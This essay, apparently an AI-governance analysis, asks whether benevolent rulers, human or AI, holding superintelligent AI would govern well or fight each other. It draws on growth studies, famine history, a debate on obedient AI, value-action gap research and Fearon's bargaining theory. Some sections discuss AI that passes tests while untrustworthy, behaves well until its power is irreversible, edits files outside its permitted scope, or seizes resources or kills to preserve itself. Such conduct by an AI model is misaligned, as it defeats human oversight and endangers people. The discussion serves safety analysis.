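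A ruler's average growth rate is a doubtful measure of how well he ruled, because it also reflects commodity prices, wars and world recessions. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) found that this average is "largely useless" for measuring a leader's true contribution, and that few leaders have a contribution distinguishable from zero. Autocracies also grew about 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than democracies in Rizio and Skali's data. If that was because they were poor or prone to war, more autocrats would look bad and fewer would look good even if none of them affected growth.

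*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids part of this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents after the Second World War. It compares economic growth in the years before and after each death. Rulers often lose power because the economy is failing, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect, but a heart attack or a plane crash can come at any time. The study leaves out assassinations, since a bad economy may provoke them.

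Jones and Olken (2005) found that economic growth changed after autocrats died but not after democratic leaders died. The change was larger where no party or legislature could contest the autocrat's decisions. Across all the deaths, the results imply that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, enough to make a country about 16% richer after ten years. Unchecked rulers therefore seem to affect growth, but the test picks up changes in either direction, so it cannot show that they do more good than harm. A 2004 draft reported that growth appeared to improve when autocrats died, but this finding deserves little weight because the abstract of the 2005 version no longer mentions it.

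Easterly thinks the effect in these deaths is too small and short-lived to explain economic miracles. If the difference between good and bad autocrats explained the highs and lows, growth would vary mostly from one autocrat to another, but in most of his samples it varied more during a single autocrat's rule. In one sample, average growth differed between autocrats by a standard deviation of 3.29 percentage points. Easterly's simulation in which leaders had no effect gave 2.94, because averages over short terms differ by chance. In a smaller sample that followed the same countries from 1962 to 1999, the actual figure was 6.52 and the simulated one 3.46, so rulers may have mattered more there.

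Democracies have probably had somewhat better economic growth than autocracies on average. Easterly (2011) found no robust difference in growth rates, only that autocracies were more volatile. Later evidence favours democracy. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) relied on democracy's tendency to spread through a region in waves, which can push a country towards democracy for reasons unrelated to its own economy. Rizio and Skali summarise their result as a rise in growth per person of roughly 1 to 1.7% a year. These comparisons don't separate corrupt autocrats from idealistic ones, so they can't show how a sincerely benevolent autocrat would perform. But the average is still relevant to a public that can't tell the two apart in advance, because it faces much the same mixture.

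Economic growth measures only part of how well a ruler governs. A government can raise incomes while it imprisons its critics, and a ruler who slows growth to clean up the rivers may be governing better than one who doesn't. Growth figures also don't show whether the people wanted the society their ruler built. The studies are useful mainly because growth is what autocrats most often promise, and there is only poor evidence that they keep that promise better than elected governments do.

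### Famine and frightened subordinates

Famines are a more direct test of whether a government serves its people, and they clearly show what happens when subordinates lie. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a reasonably free press. He reasoned that newspapers and opposition parties tell the government that people are starving, and that elections give leaders, who rarely go hungry themselves, a reason to act.

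Sen's main contrast is China's Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to collectivise and industrialise the country rapidly. Local officials competed to report record harvests, and the government took grain from villages based on those reports. Millions starved. Rizio and Skali cite studies that find damage to education and growth decades later in the places that applied the policies most intensely. Mao may well have believed he was building a better society, and the officials who knew otherwise had good reason to keep quiet.

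Critics of Amartya Sen's claim that famines don't occur in functioning democracies point to deaths in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67 and in Niger in 2005, both under elected governments. Defenders can reply that these were not full famines, or that Niger's democracy was barely functioning, but each reply makes the claim harder to test. Sen also stressed that democratic India had done much worse at ending everyday malnutrition, which gets less press coverage. The counterexamples don't refute the weaker claim that a free press and elections make mass starvation much less likely.

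A superintelligence could replace the newspapers in Sen's argument by reporting where people are starving, but it could not replace the elections. Its owner would not need votes, so he would send food only if he cared about the people starving.

### Would secure power make its holder better?

Seth Herd and a writer who uses the name cousin_it published a debate in August 2026 on how risky it would be if powerful AI obeyed one or a few people. They exchanged statements privately for a month, each revising their own to withstand the other's arguments, and published after about ten rounds, when both were content to stop. Both would prefer a value-aligned AI, or no superintelligence at all, but they still disagree about whether obedient AI, if it arrives anyway, would be worse with a few masters or many. Half of the debate concerns the dangers of spreading such AI widely, and the other half concerns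 the character of those who hold power.

Herd argues that history is misleading because no ruler has ever been secure. Most monarchs knew that they and their families might be tortured and killed if they lost power, and they acted out of fear. They were also short of resources. His example is late Russian serfdom, though he says his knowledge of the period comes from asking AI models about it. He argues that the nobles treated their serfs brutally mainly for the income, and seldom because they enjoyed cruelty. Some of the worst abuses seem to have come from nobles facing financial ruin.

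A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and almost unlimited wealth, and could make everyone else rich just by telling it to. Herd thinks most people have more goodwill than ill will towards others. His argument assumes no more than that, because even slight goodwill is enough to make a ruler generous when giving requires almost no sacrifice. The AI would also tell the ruler the truth unless he asked it not to. Past rulers became deluded because their courtiers flattered them without being asked, but this one would have to ask for flattery and would remember asking.

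Herd then argues that the ruler's starting values matter less than people suppose, because circumstances shape character and the ruler's circumstances would be the best anyone has ever had. He thinks that over decades or centuries of safety, good advice and criticism, a fairly decent person would become a better one. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99%, with a 1 to 10% risk of a very bad one if a sadist or someone without empathy takes control. These percentages are personal estimates, not based on data or a model. He says that his uncertainty is large and that he could find little serious work on the question.

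Cousin_it replies that people have generally fared worse the more absolute their ruler's power was, and gives the example of Leopold II, king of the Belgians. Leopold treated his Belgian subjects well, but his rule was horrific in the Congo, where nobody could hold him to account. He ruled both in the same years, so his character alone cannot explain the difference.

Cousin_it also doubts that a ruler would keep an honest adviser. Rulers have always preferred yes-men, and a ruler who can choose how his AI behaves will make it agree with him. His sense of his own importance would then grow unchecked, and other people would come to seem less real to him. Even a ruler who sincerely wanted to do good could impose his religion or ideology on everyone. Cousin_it's examples are conversion therapy for gay people and the Soviet project to create a new kind of human being.

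Cousin_it also doubts that people will be generous just because it costs them little. Rich societies could already prevent much of their homelessness at little cost, and they haven't. Herd replies that people today still compete for resources, and that even 1% of a superintelligence's output would make everyone richer than they have ever been. That would be a fair reply if material comfort were the only concern.

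A commenter on the debate made a different objection, that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve morally because something goes wrong, such as a quarrel that makes them see how they have behaved. A ruler whose AI removes every difficulty would have to choose discomfort over endless entertainment. The commenter imagines a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and never faces a challenge he didn't request. Few people would expect him to grow into the best version of himself.

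The same commenter argued that a ruler will not necessarily put things right given enough time. Suppose that on any given day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the ruler asks his AI for searching moral advice and takes it to heart. Over a century, the chance that he does so at least once is about 97%. But he might first make a request that rules this out, such as telling the AI never to upset him again or to strengthen his faith in his present ideals. If the daily chance of such a request is 3 in 10,000, the chance that the good request comes first is only 25%. The numbers are invented, but for any pair of permanent changes, the chance that the good one comes first depends on the relative likelihood of the two, however long the ruler lives.

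Herd accepts that leaders gather flatterers and double down on bad decisions, and that these habits could keep a ruler's views from changing in the short term. He also replies that the ruler need not improve, because ordinary goodwill backed by that much power would already do a great deal of good. With that reply, he gives up the most original part of his case, and the outcome then depends on the ruler's existing ideas about what is good for people.

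### A ruler who needs nobody

Herd is right that much of the historical evidence concerns rulers unlike one with robots and a superintelligence. Leopold's rule in the Congo centered on forcing people to collect rubber, which such a ruler would not need to do. Leopold also had both more power and more to gain in the Congo than in Belgium, so comparing his rule in the two places can't show which difference made him worse. The theft that ruined many autocracies might also stop once the ruler had everything he could want.

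But it might not stop, because some rulers wanted far more than they needed. Mobutu Sese Seko amassed roughly $5 billion while ruling Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to figures Rizio and Skali cite. Some of that probably went on buying loyalty, which an AI would make unnecessary, but no one needs $5 billion to be comfortable. In 1977 Jean-Bédel Bokassa crowned himself emperor of what is now the Central African Republic, in a ceremony that cost an estimated $30 million. A superintelligence can supply any amount of food and housing, but only one person can be the most admired in the world. The right to decide what kind of society everyone lives in, which the two company heads disagree about, also stays scarce however rich the world becomes.

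Experiments by Bendahan and colleagues count against the idea that corruption comes from fear. Leaders in their games had complete control over the payments, so followers' feelings could not affect what leaders earned, but leaders with more power still behaved more selfishly. The games do not test Herd's other claim, about scarcity, because leaders could only become richer by making their followers poorer. A better test would give leaders so much money that they would not notice the loss from sharing, and see whether they still interfered in how their followers lived.

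The successes of past autocrats are the least useful evidence about a ruler who needs nobody's labour or loyalty. Rizio and Skali review several economic models of why an autocrat might promote growth, and most of them rest on self-interest. An autocrat who owns much of the economy gains when it grows. In a model by Besley and Kudamatsu, autocracies do well when the elite that put the ruler in power can safely remove him for governing badly. Rizio and Skali's count of successful autocrats therefore includes rulers who governed well only out of self-interest, and they treat it as an upper limit on the number of benevolent ones. A ruler who needs nobody's labour or loyalty has none of these reasons to govern well. He loses some of the old motives for both cruelty and restraint, and there is no historical example of how such a ruler behaves.

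An honest AI could make errors caused by ignorance much rarer, but errors about what is worth wanting would remain. Herd gives the example of a Soviet official in Ryazan who promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production and met the target by slaughtering so many animals that output collapsed in later years. An honest AI would have detected this quickly.

Most of Herd's optimism therefore depends on the AI adviser staying honest, and the ruler can end that honesty by telling it once to stop criticizing him. He makes this choice soon after taking power, when he is least likely to welcome criticism. Herd agrees that competition for power makes people worse. Someone who has just won the largest power struggle in history will be suspicious and used to thinking of critics as enemies, and the improvement that Herd expects from security will not have begun.

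## Can an AI vouch for its own values?

A value-aligned AI that ruled by its own judgement might avoid much of what goes wrong with human rulers. It need not have fought its way to power, and it has no ancestors who gained by seizing power while believing they did it for the tribe. This is the strongest reply to the benevolent-dictator objection, because someone who makes it can accept everything psychologists and historians have learned about people and still deny that it applies to a machine.

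### A mind without ancestors

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length plan for building a benevolent AI, explains why self-flattery might be peculiar to evolved creatures. He imagines four equally able candidates for chief of a hunter-gatherer tribe. The first admits that he wants the perks. The second wants to serve the tribe and expects to do about as well as anyone else. The third also wants to serve, and sincerely but wrongly believes that he would do far better than his rivals. The fourth wants the perks and lies about how well she would do. The tribe has no reason to back the candidate who admits he wants the perks, the modest one has nothing special to promise, and the liar is likely to be caught. The sincerely mistaken candidate wins, so over many generations evolution favours people who sincerely overrate themselves.

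Yudkowsky listed the conditions that would reproduce this bias in an AI. Minds would have to compete and cooperate, be able to lie, and have something like a face that shows what they really believe and is hard to fake. He thought nobody could create all these conditions by accident. Without them, he argued, an AI is as likely to bias its beliefs in favour of a tadpole as in favour of itself. He conceded that a malfunction is more likely to affect something inside the AI than a tadpole, but he didn't expect the resulting self-regard to last.

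In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that for power to corrupt a Friendly AI (his term for one that reliably benefits humans) "would be like it starting to bleed red blood". He therefore would not recommend his rule against seizing power to a society of well-calibrated AIs, meaning ones that are right nine times in ten when they are 90% sure.

An AI without this bias could still seek power. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2001 that being able to do more helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so AIs with very different goals will all tend to make themselves more effective. He denied only that a Friendly AI would pursue power at the expense of its goal: "No temptation would exist." That is reassuring if the goal is right. A human ruler with a mistaken ideal may lose interest in it and settle for personal luxury, but an incorruptible AI with the same ideal would carry it out.

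Some readers of the 2008 essay replied that corruption is only one reason to distrust an agent who thinks the end justifies the means. Jef Allbright argued that the consequences of an action multiply so quickly that no reasoner, evolved or not, can get far by betting on specific long-term results. Phil Goetz agreed, and complained that Yudkowsky had blamed human fallibility for a problem that arises partly because the world is unpredictable. If a plan to end war depends on 20 independent predictions, and an AI has a 97% chance of being right about each, it has a 54% chance of being right about all of them.

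A well-calibrated AI would know that its chance was 54% and could take that into account, so in theory this point does not refute Yudkowsky's position. In practice, the public would have to know that the AI was well calibrated. An overconfident AI would report a higher number and sound just as sure of it.

Goetz also asked whether AIs might behave corruptly because corruption benefits them. If several AIs compete for resources, one that reasons well may conclude that it should grab them before the others do, even though nothing in its origins disposes it to greed. Another commenter imagined an AI that was convinced it was humanity's only protection against hostile AIs, and might therefore judge that it was justified in killing a million people to protect itself. Goetz thought Yudkowsky's claim might hold only for a single AI in complete control of the world. If so, the claim would not cover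 how that AI behaved while it was gaining control.

### What training puts in evolution's place

In 2001 Yudkowsky expected programmers to design an AI's goals deliberately, but developers now train language models instead. A model first learns to predict vast amounts of human writing, then further training strengthens the kinds of response that human raters or other models score highly. The first stage may pass on human habits of thought even though the model did not evolve. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the AI company Anthropic intends its model Claude to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) expect Claude to reason with human concepts by default because it learned from human text.

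The second stage resembles the contest to be chief, because possible responses compete for approval and some of them can be false. But a rater who reads only text can't check a speaker's face for signs of lying, so an insincere answer can score as well as a sincere one. This kind of training therefore needn't produce an AI that sincerely overrates itself. It could produce one whose descriptions of itself have little to do with how it behaves, which is no better for anyone relying on them. Developers might accidentally make a model flatter itself sincerely if they trained it until it passed a lie detector that read its internal activity. This is speculation, but it follows from Yudkowsky's account of how people came to overrate themselves sincerely.

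Suppose that 20 of 100 AI systems would rule well, and that training has rewarded all 100 for describing themselves as caring and honest. All 100 will then describe themselves that way, so hearing it from one of them leaves the chance that it would rule well at 20%. The human candidates' belief in themselves was slightly better evidence, since it raised the chance from 20% to 22%.

A defender of such training could say that it changes more than what a model says about itself. Askell and colleagues report that training Claude to show even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is, so a model that learns to describe itself as honest may become more honest. If so, perhaps 40 of the 100 would rule well. That would be a gain, but the other 60 would describe themselves in the same way, so the descriptions would not help anyone tell which were which.

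Claude's agreement with its constitution is weak evidence for the same reason. Anthropic's introduction to the document, *Claude’s new constitution*, explains that Claude uses the constitution to write training data and rank possible responses, and that the company can train future versions on the results. A later model's agreement may therefore partly reflect data that an earlier model wrote or ranked using the constitution. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, and they do not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that they got it right. An objection from Claude to part of the constitution would be more informative, because its training pushes it towards agreement.

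### Stated values and actual choices

Researchers can test a model's description of its own values by comparing it with the model's choices. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, did this with 56 values, such as loyalty, equality and social power, in 132 settings that combined 12 countries with 11 topics. They asked each model how much it agreed with a value in a given setting. In a separate task, the model chose between two actions, one expressing the value and the other rejecting it. They averaged the answers over eight wordings of each question.

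Shen and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all since superseded by newer models. They describe the gaps between the models' stated values and chosen actions as alarming, and scores on their main measure were low, ranging from 0.18 to 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But this measure depends on how well statements and actions match when a model disagrees with a value, which happened only about 20 to 30% of the time. The results look better in a plain count of 7,392 comparisons, where the stated value and the chosen action clashed between 14% (GPT-4o) and 19% (GPT-3.5-turbo) of the time. If the two answers were unrelated, and each was "agree" 75% of the time, they would clash in about 38% of cases. The models' statements therefore did predict their choices, though far from perfectly.

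Some of the clashes may also be errors in the test. In a question about work in India, one model rejected social power, then chose to make decisions for its team and hold everyone to its deadlines. Shen and colleagues counted this as endorsing social power, but many people would call it management. People who checked a sample of the actions for the study judged 88% of them correct, so doubtful labels could account for a fair share of the clashes.

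For a would-be ruler, the direction of a clash between stated values and actions matters more than the total number of clashes. Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed a value and then chose the action against it in 903 cases, or 12% of all comparisons. GPT-3.5-turbo did this only 36 times, and in nearly all its clashes it acted on a value it had not endorsed. A public relying on a ruler's promises should worry most about values he professes but doesn't act on, and a single consistency score doesn't show how often that happens.

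*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more natural material, 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. It compared the values that ten leading models of the time showed in their decisions with the values they reported on a standard questionnaire. The correlation was 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for 55 human participants, so the models described themselves about as badly as people did. A correlation of 0.3 means that self-report accounts for about 9% of the variation in the values shown in decisions, close to the figure for people's ratings of their own abilities.

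*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested models in 4,941 scenarios, in which they stated their values, reasoned about the situation and then wrote dialogue. Even when the models reasoned explicitly, their dialogue did not fully match their stated values. An external automated auditor brought the two closer more reliably when it checked and rewrote the finished text than when it intervened in the reasoning.

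None of these studies shows that a model was lying. People can sincerely say they value exercise and then skip it. The studies also measure advice, written dialogue and choices between descriptions, which are closer to conduct than questionnaire answers are but still very different from governing.

### Looking inward

A model might describe its values more accurately if it could observe its own workings directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey tested whether models can do this. A model processes text as patterns of numerical activity. Lindsey found the pattern associated with a particular concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, which has since been superseded, was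 one of the best performers. It detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings.

This is impressive in one respect, because the model could not have found the answer in the conversation and must have relied on its internal state. But it noticed only one event in five, which is too few for its reports to be much use. Another of Lindsey's experiments is more troubling. He put an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model said it had not. When he also injected the matching concept into its earlier activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and give a reason for it. Somebody with access to a model's internals can therefore change what it says about its own intentions, and the model may not notice.

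Introspection may improve, and perhaps already has in newer models. But even perfect introspection would show an agent only its current states, and unchecked power could change those. A person can truthfully say he has no wish to dominate anyone and still develop one after ten years in office. An AI could likewise report all its current states accurately and be wrong about how a new position would change it.

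### A rule for an AI that has been persuaded

Askell and colleagues ask Claude to put being "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI, above being broadly ethical. They reason that training is imperfect, so any version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views without anyone noticing. They therefore want Claude to respect oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". Claude does not have to obey anyone blindly, including Anthropic. It may object or decline to help, but should not actively resist when people with proper authority tell it to stop.

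The constitution also contains hard constraints, a short list of things Claude should never do. One is helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Askell and colleagues want Claude to keep to these constraints "even in contexts where it has somehow been convinced that ethics requires otherwise". If a company head argued to Claude that the world would be better off under his rule, and Claude could find no flaw in the argument, Claude should still refuse to help him seize control.

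This is Yudkowsky's corrupted-hardware rule applied to an AI. Askell and colleagues worry about errors from faulty training and skilful manipulators, rather than from evolution as Yudkowsky did, but the rule works the same way. An agent that has reason to think such arguments will persuade it wrongly more often than rightly does better to ignore them all, including the occasional sound one. Claude would presumably turn down an offer to rule the world if it followed this rule.

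Yudkowsky had already seen in 2001 that an AI might need such rules, even though he was confident that power would not corrupt it. His example was a rule against ever hiding its actions from its programmers. He thought an AI would be right to drop this rule once it became wise enough. But if a young AI concluded that it was already wise enough, the most likely explanation would be that something had gone wrong with it. He compared such an AI to a person who thinks he is too altruistic to worry about being corrupted by power.

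He then proposed that the rule could lapse once the AI was more intelligent than any human by a healthy margin. He thought this would probably be safe because an AI would not be tempted to overrate its intelligence to escape an inconvenient rule. The proposal depends on the AI being free of self-serving bias, which training may fail to achieve. Askell and colleagues face a similar difficulty, since they give oversight priority only during the current period of AI development. Somebody will have to decide when that period is over, and if the AI decides, everyone else will again be relying on its self-assessment.

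The rule has two other weaknesses. The same training produces both Claude's values and its commitment to oversight, so a fault in one may come with a fault in the other. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing, both would fail 1% of the time, but if they always failed together, both would fail 10% of the time. The rule also benefits whoever does the overseeing, such as a company that trains its AI not to resist correction, even if the company's reasons are good. The hard constraint helps only if the AI recognises an illegitimate grab for power when its own maker attempts one.

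### Evidence from outside

Developers can test how a model behaves instead of asking it about its values. Suppose a model is allowed to change only certain files but sometimes changes others in internal tests. Its developer then has a good reason to hold it back, however well it describes its intentions.

A failed test is usually much stronger evidence than a passed one. Suppose that half of all systems are trustworthy, and that a test fails 5% of the trustworthy ones and 40% of the rest. A system that fails then has an 89% chance of being untrustworthy, but one that passes has only a 61% chance of being trustworthy, because most untrustworthy systems pass too. If the untrustworthy systems can recognise most tests and behave well in them, so that only 10% fail, passing raises the chance of trustworthiness only from 50% to 51%. Testing is therefore least informative for systems that can outthink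 their examiners, which by definition include any superintelligence.

Inspecting a model's internals would avoid this problem if researchers could read its aims directly, whatever it did in tests. They can already find patterns that correspond to some concepts, as Lindsey did. But to recognise a pattern as a sign of deception, they need examples in which they already know the model is deceiving someone, and a superintelligence might deceive in ways no human has thought of. It might also represent its plans in concepts people do not have. And if an AI has never held great power, the aims it would form in that position may not exist yet.

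People trust each other mostly on the basis of track records, and an AI can build one faster than any politician. If a model completes a million tasks without once abusing its position, its developer can be 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than about three in a million similar tasks. But people could still switch the model off during all of those tasks, so its record may not predict how it would behave once they no longer could. Leopold II's good record in Belgium, where he was a constitutional monarch, did not predict what he did in the Congo, where his power was absolute. The record may also belong to a different system, because developers replace their models every few months and train each new one differently.

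One advantage an AI has over a human candidate is that its developers can place copies of it in thousands of simulated governments and watch what they do with power. They can also give the real system authority in stages and take it back if something goes wrong. But a system that wanted to keep power would have good reason to behave well at each stage, because it could still lose its authority. Developers would therefore have no direct evidence of how it would behave once nobody could take its power back. If they gave it that much power to find out, they could not remove it if it behaved badly.

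## Why would benevolent rulers fight each other?

The objection's third premise is that sincere rulers can want incompatible worlds. Even if both company heads from the opening example are right about their own motives, they disagree about whether people should be allowed to redesign their own minds.

Two people can care equally about everyone and still disagree about what matters most. A ruler who puts welfare first might ban a drug that ruins one user in fifty, while one who puts liberty first would leave the choice to the users. A devout ruler may believe that a comfortable world without faith would deny billions of people salvation. A ruler who values future people as much as living ones may ask today's population to give up a great deal for people who will live in ten thousand years. In a democracy, such people argue, take turns in office and seldom get everything they want. They have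 much more reason to fight if the world can follow only one plan and nobody can reverse the choice.

Two benevolent rulers with different plans might still bargain instead of fighting, since a war would kill some of the people both want to help. Whether they fight depends on how bad each thinks the other's plan is compared with a war, and on whether they can trust each other to keep a bargain.

### When striking first pays

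To see how two altruists could end up at war, suppose each ruler rates a world run on its own plan at 1, a world run on the rival's plan at 0.6 and a worthless future at 0. A war would lower the value of the outcome by 0.1 for each of them, whoever won. If they tossed a coin to decide whose plan to follow, the expected value for each would be 0.8, the average of 1 and 0.6. A war that each had an equal chance of winning would be worth only 0.7, so both would prefer the coin toss.

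Suppose whoever strikes first wins 80% of the time. Striking first is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.82, while a ruler who is struck first gets 0.58. If both strike at once, the odds are even again. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to one ruler.

| | The rival waits | The rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **The ruler waits** | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| **The ruler strikes** | 0.82 | 0.70 |

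Striking is better for each ruler whatever the other does, so both strike and get 0.7, although both would have preferred the coin toss at 0.8. Neither is being selfish, because the numbers measure how good each thinks the world would be for everyone.

The result depends on v, the value each ruler puts on the rival's plan. Striking first raises a ruler's chance of success from 50% to 80%, and each ruler considers the world better by 1 − v if it succeeds than if its rival does. A ruler therefore does better by striking first when 0.3(1 − v) is greater than 0.1, or when v is below about 0.67. At a v of 0.7, each ruler would keep the peace as long as it expected the other to. But if it expected an attack, it would do better to attack as well (0.75) than to wait (0.66).

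Benevolence can make a ruler either less or more willing to fight. A benevolent ruler counts every death in the war as a loss, which a selfish one may not. But it also cares about what happens to everyone afterwards. A selfish ruler might accept exile and a large fortune, whereas an altruist who expects the other side to ruin billions of lives will not take a bribe to allow it. If the altruist also counts all the people who might live over the next million years, even a war that kills millions can seem like a small loss by comparison.

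### Why they might fail to strike a bargain

Political scientists have studied a similar problem between states. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the puzzle that war destroys things both sides want, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In its example, two players can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so any division that gives each more than $30 is better for both. The two rulers have similar room to bargain if neither gains by striking first. Any lottery that gives each plan between a 25% and a 75% chance is better for both than a war at even odds.

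One reason rational leaders may miss such a deal is that they know things about their own strength or resolve that the other side does not, and they gain by misrepresenting them. Before the Russo-Japanese war of 1904, Japan's leaders knew much better than the Russians how well their army could fight. Fearon argues that they could not simply tell the Russians, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them and because explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. The developer of a secret AI would face the same difficulty. In the rulers' example, if each privately believes it has more than a 75% chance of winning, both will prefer war to the coin toss, though at least one must be wrong.

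A ruler also can't directly observe how strong his rival's moral convictions are. A ruler who says he could never accept his rival's plan can claim a larger share of the bargain, so he has a reason to exaggerate, and his rival has a reason to doubt him even when he is telling the truth.

Rivals may also be unable to commit to a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. The threat of later punishment often deters cheating between people who deal with each other repeatedly, but it doesn't work here because the victim may be dead.

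Fearon derives a condition for when this makes peace impossible. Let p₁ be one side's chance of winning if it attacks and p₂ its chance if it is attacked. No peaceful settlement can hold without enforcement if p₁ − p₂ is greater than the two sides' combined costs of fighting, measured relative to what they stand to gain. For the rulers, p₁ − p₂ is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. Each stands to gain 0.4 by getting its own plan instead of the rival's, so a cost of 0.1 is a quarter of the stakes, and the combined cost is 0.5. Since 0.6 is greater than 0.5, no deal can hold without enforcement. This is also why v matters so much, since any given cost of war is smaller relative to the stakes when the two plans are further apart.

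A shift in power can cause a war even without any advantage to striking first. Suppose that the two rulers are equally strong today, but one has an AI that is improving faster and will soon make that ruler nearly unbeatable. That ruler may promise to honour the coin toss, but once it is strong enough it can impose its own plan, and the weaker ruler will then do better to submit than to fight. If the weaker ruler expects this, it has reason to fight now, because fighting at even odds is worth 0.7 to it and submitting later is worth only 0.6. The stronger ruler may fully intend to keep its promise, but the weaker ruler has to judge that intention from outside.

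Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in attacking early, but they did not conclude that one side would always have to attack the other, since they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages make war likelier by leaving less room for a deal, and that fear of a rival's future strength is a more common cause. Rulers with a new kind of AI would have no such years of peace to reassure them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to their situation and claims that private information and, especially, the inability to commit create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

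Fearon also considers stakes that nobody can divide, such as which prince should sit on the throne of Spain. He finds this the least convincing cause, because the parties can usually offer money, trade one issue for another or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. Benevolent rulers might find it harder to divide what they are fighting over. The company head who thinks redesigned minds are a catastrophe will not be content with forbidding them in half the world, because she cares about the people in the other half too. The rulers could still draw lots, but the loser would have to stand aside. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, and the rulers' case illustrates why, since a lottery can settle their dispute only if the loser will accept the result.

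### If a slightly wrong plan is worthless

The example may have been too generous in assuming that each ruler sees the rival's plan as fairly good. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a future can lose nearly all its worth if whoever shapes it gets one important thing wrong. For example, an AI that did not understand boredom might fill the universe with the same excellent experience repeated forever.

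In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who later co-wrote Claude's constitution, asks whether this argument also applies to other humans. In his reconstruction, two measures of what is good may agree closely about the ordinary situations in which people compare them, but an optimiser searches a far larger range of possibilities for whatever scores highest on its own measure. It finds outcomes so unusual that the measures no longer agree, and the best possible world by one measure may be no better than a random one by the other. This is called extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that measures stop working once people aim at them.

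That argument also applies to differences between humans. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with a life of perfect experiences inside a simulation, which Yudkowsky gives as examples of a ruined future. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. They agree on many practical questions, but with unlimited power classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer to empty it. Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observes that utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of strict rules all approve of charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor; their theories diverge only when taken to extremes.

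Two rulers who agree about nine of the ten things a good future needs can still have reason to fight, depending on how the value of those things combines. Suppose the ten things include freedom, friendship and contact with reality, and the rival's plan provides nine of them perfectly but leaves out the tenth. If the value of a future is the average of its ten scores, the rival's plan is worth 0.9, and a first strike in the earlier example is worse than the coin toss. If the scores multiply together, the single zero makes the rival's plan worth nothing, so a first strike is worth 0.7 and the coin toss only 0.5.

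According to Carlsmith, the reply that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough is a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Yudkowsky himself argues that reality corrects false beliefs about the world but does not correct goals in the same way, which he uses to explain why an AI's values could drift anywhere as it reflects on them. Carlsmith asks why human reflection should be any different. People's values start out closer to each other's than to an AI's, but nobody has shown that they start close enough for reflection to bring people to agreement.

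Carlsmith does not accept the conclusion that nobody can trust anyone else with the future. He extends the reasoning to show how strange it becomes. Reading a book or falling in love can slightly alter a person's values, so someone who took the argument seriously would have to seize power at once, before their values changed. He adds that this is not Yudkowsky's view, and that nearly every assumption behind the argument is questionable. He thinks a great many humans would produce a future far better than a worthless one. If he is right, v is well above 0 for most pairs of people, but it may or may not be above 0.67.

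He also thinks we should be wary of focusing on how good the world would be under a given person's total control. People have never had identical values, and they can live together partly because checks and balances keep them from finding out what their neighbours would do as "superintelligent dictators". On this view, much of what looks like a problem with the AI's values is a problem with the balance of power. A commenter on the essay pointed out that if people with different values were a threat just by existing, ordinary population growth would be a disaster too. The two rulers in the example differ from newborns, though, because they would have the power to redesign the world.

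### Respect for other people's boundaries

So far, each ruler has scored the whole world by its own values and fought for the highest score. In *Being Nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith argues that this leaves out much of what makes someone good. (Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips.) Good people give some weight to what others want, even when they think others want the wrong things. For example, they don't break into a neighbour's garden to replace a statue they find ugly, even if they are sure of their taste.

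Carlsmith imagines people who obey the law, treat everyone kindly and spend all their spare money on paperclips. A liberal society can accommodate them because it doesn't require its members to want the same things, only to respect certain boundaries and deal with each other on fair terms. He contrasts their preference for paperclips with "meddling preferences", which are about what other people do with their own lives and property. A ruler whose goodness consists of such preferences has a reason to fight everyone who disagrees.

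In the worked example, suppose respect for boundaries leads each ruler to regard an unprovoked attack as a wrong that makes the outcome 0.05 worse. The value of striking first then falls from 0.82 to 0.77, and both rulers prefer the coin toss again. A ruler would prefer to attack only if he valued his rival's plan at less than 0.5. The rulers might also rate each other's plans more highly if each trusted the other to leave reasonable room for people who disagreed.

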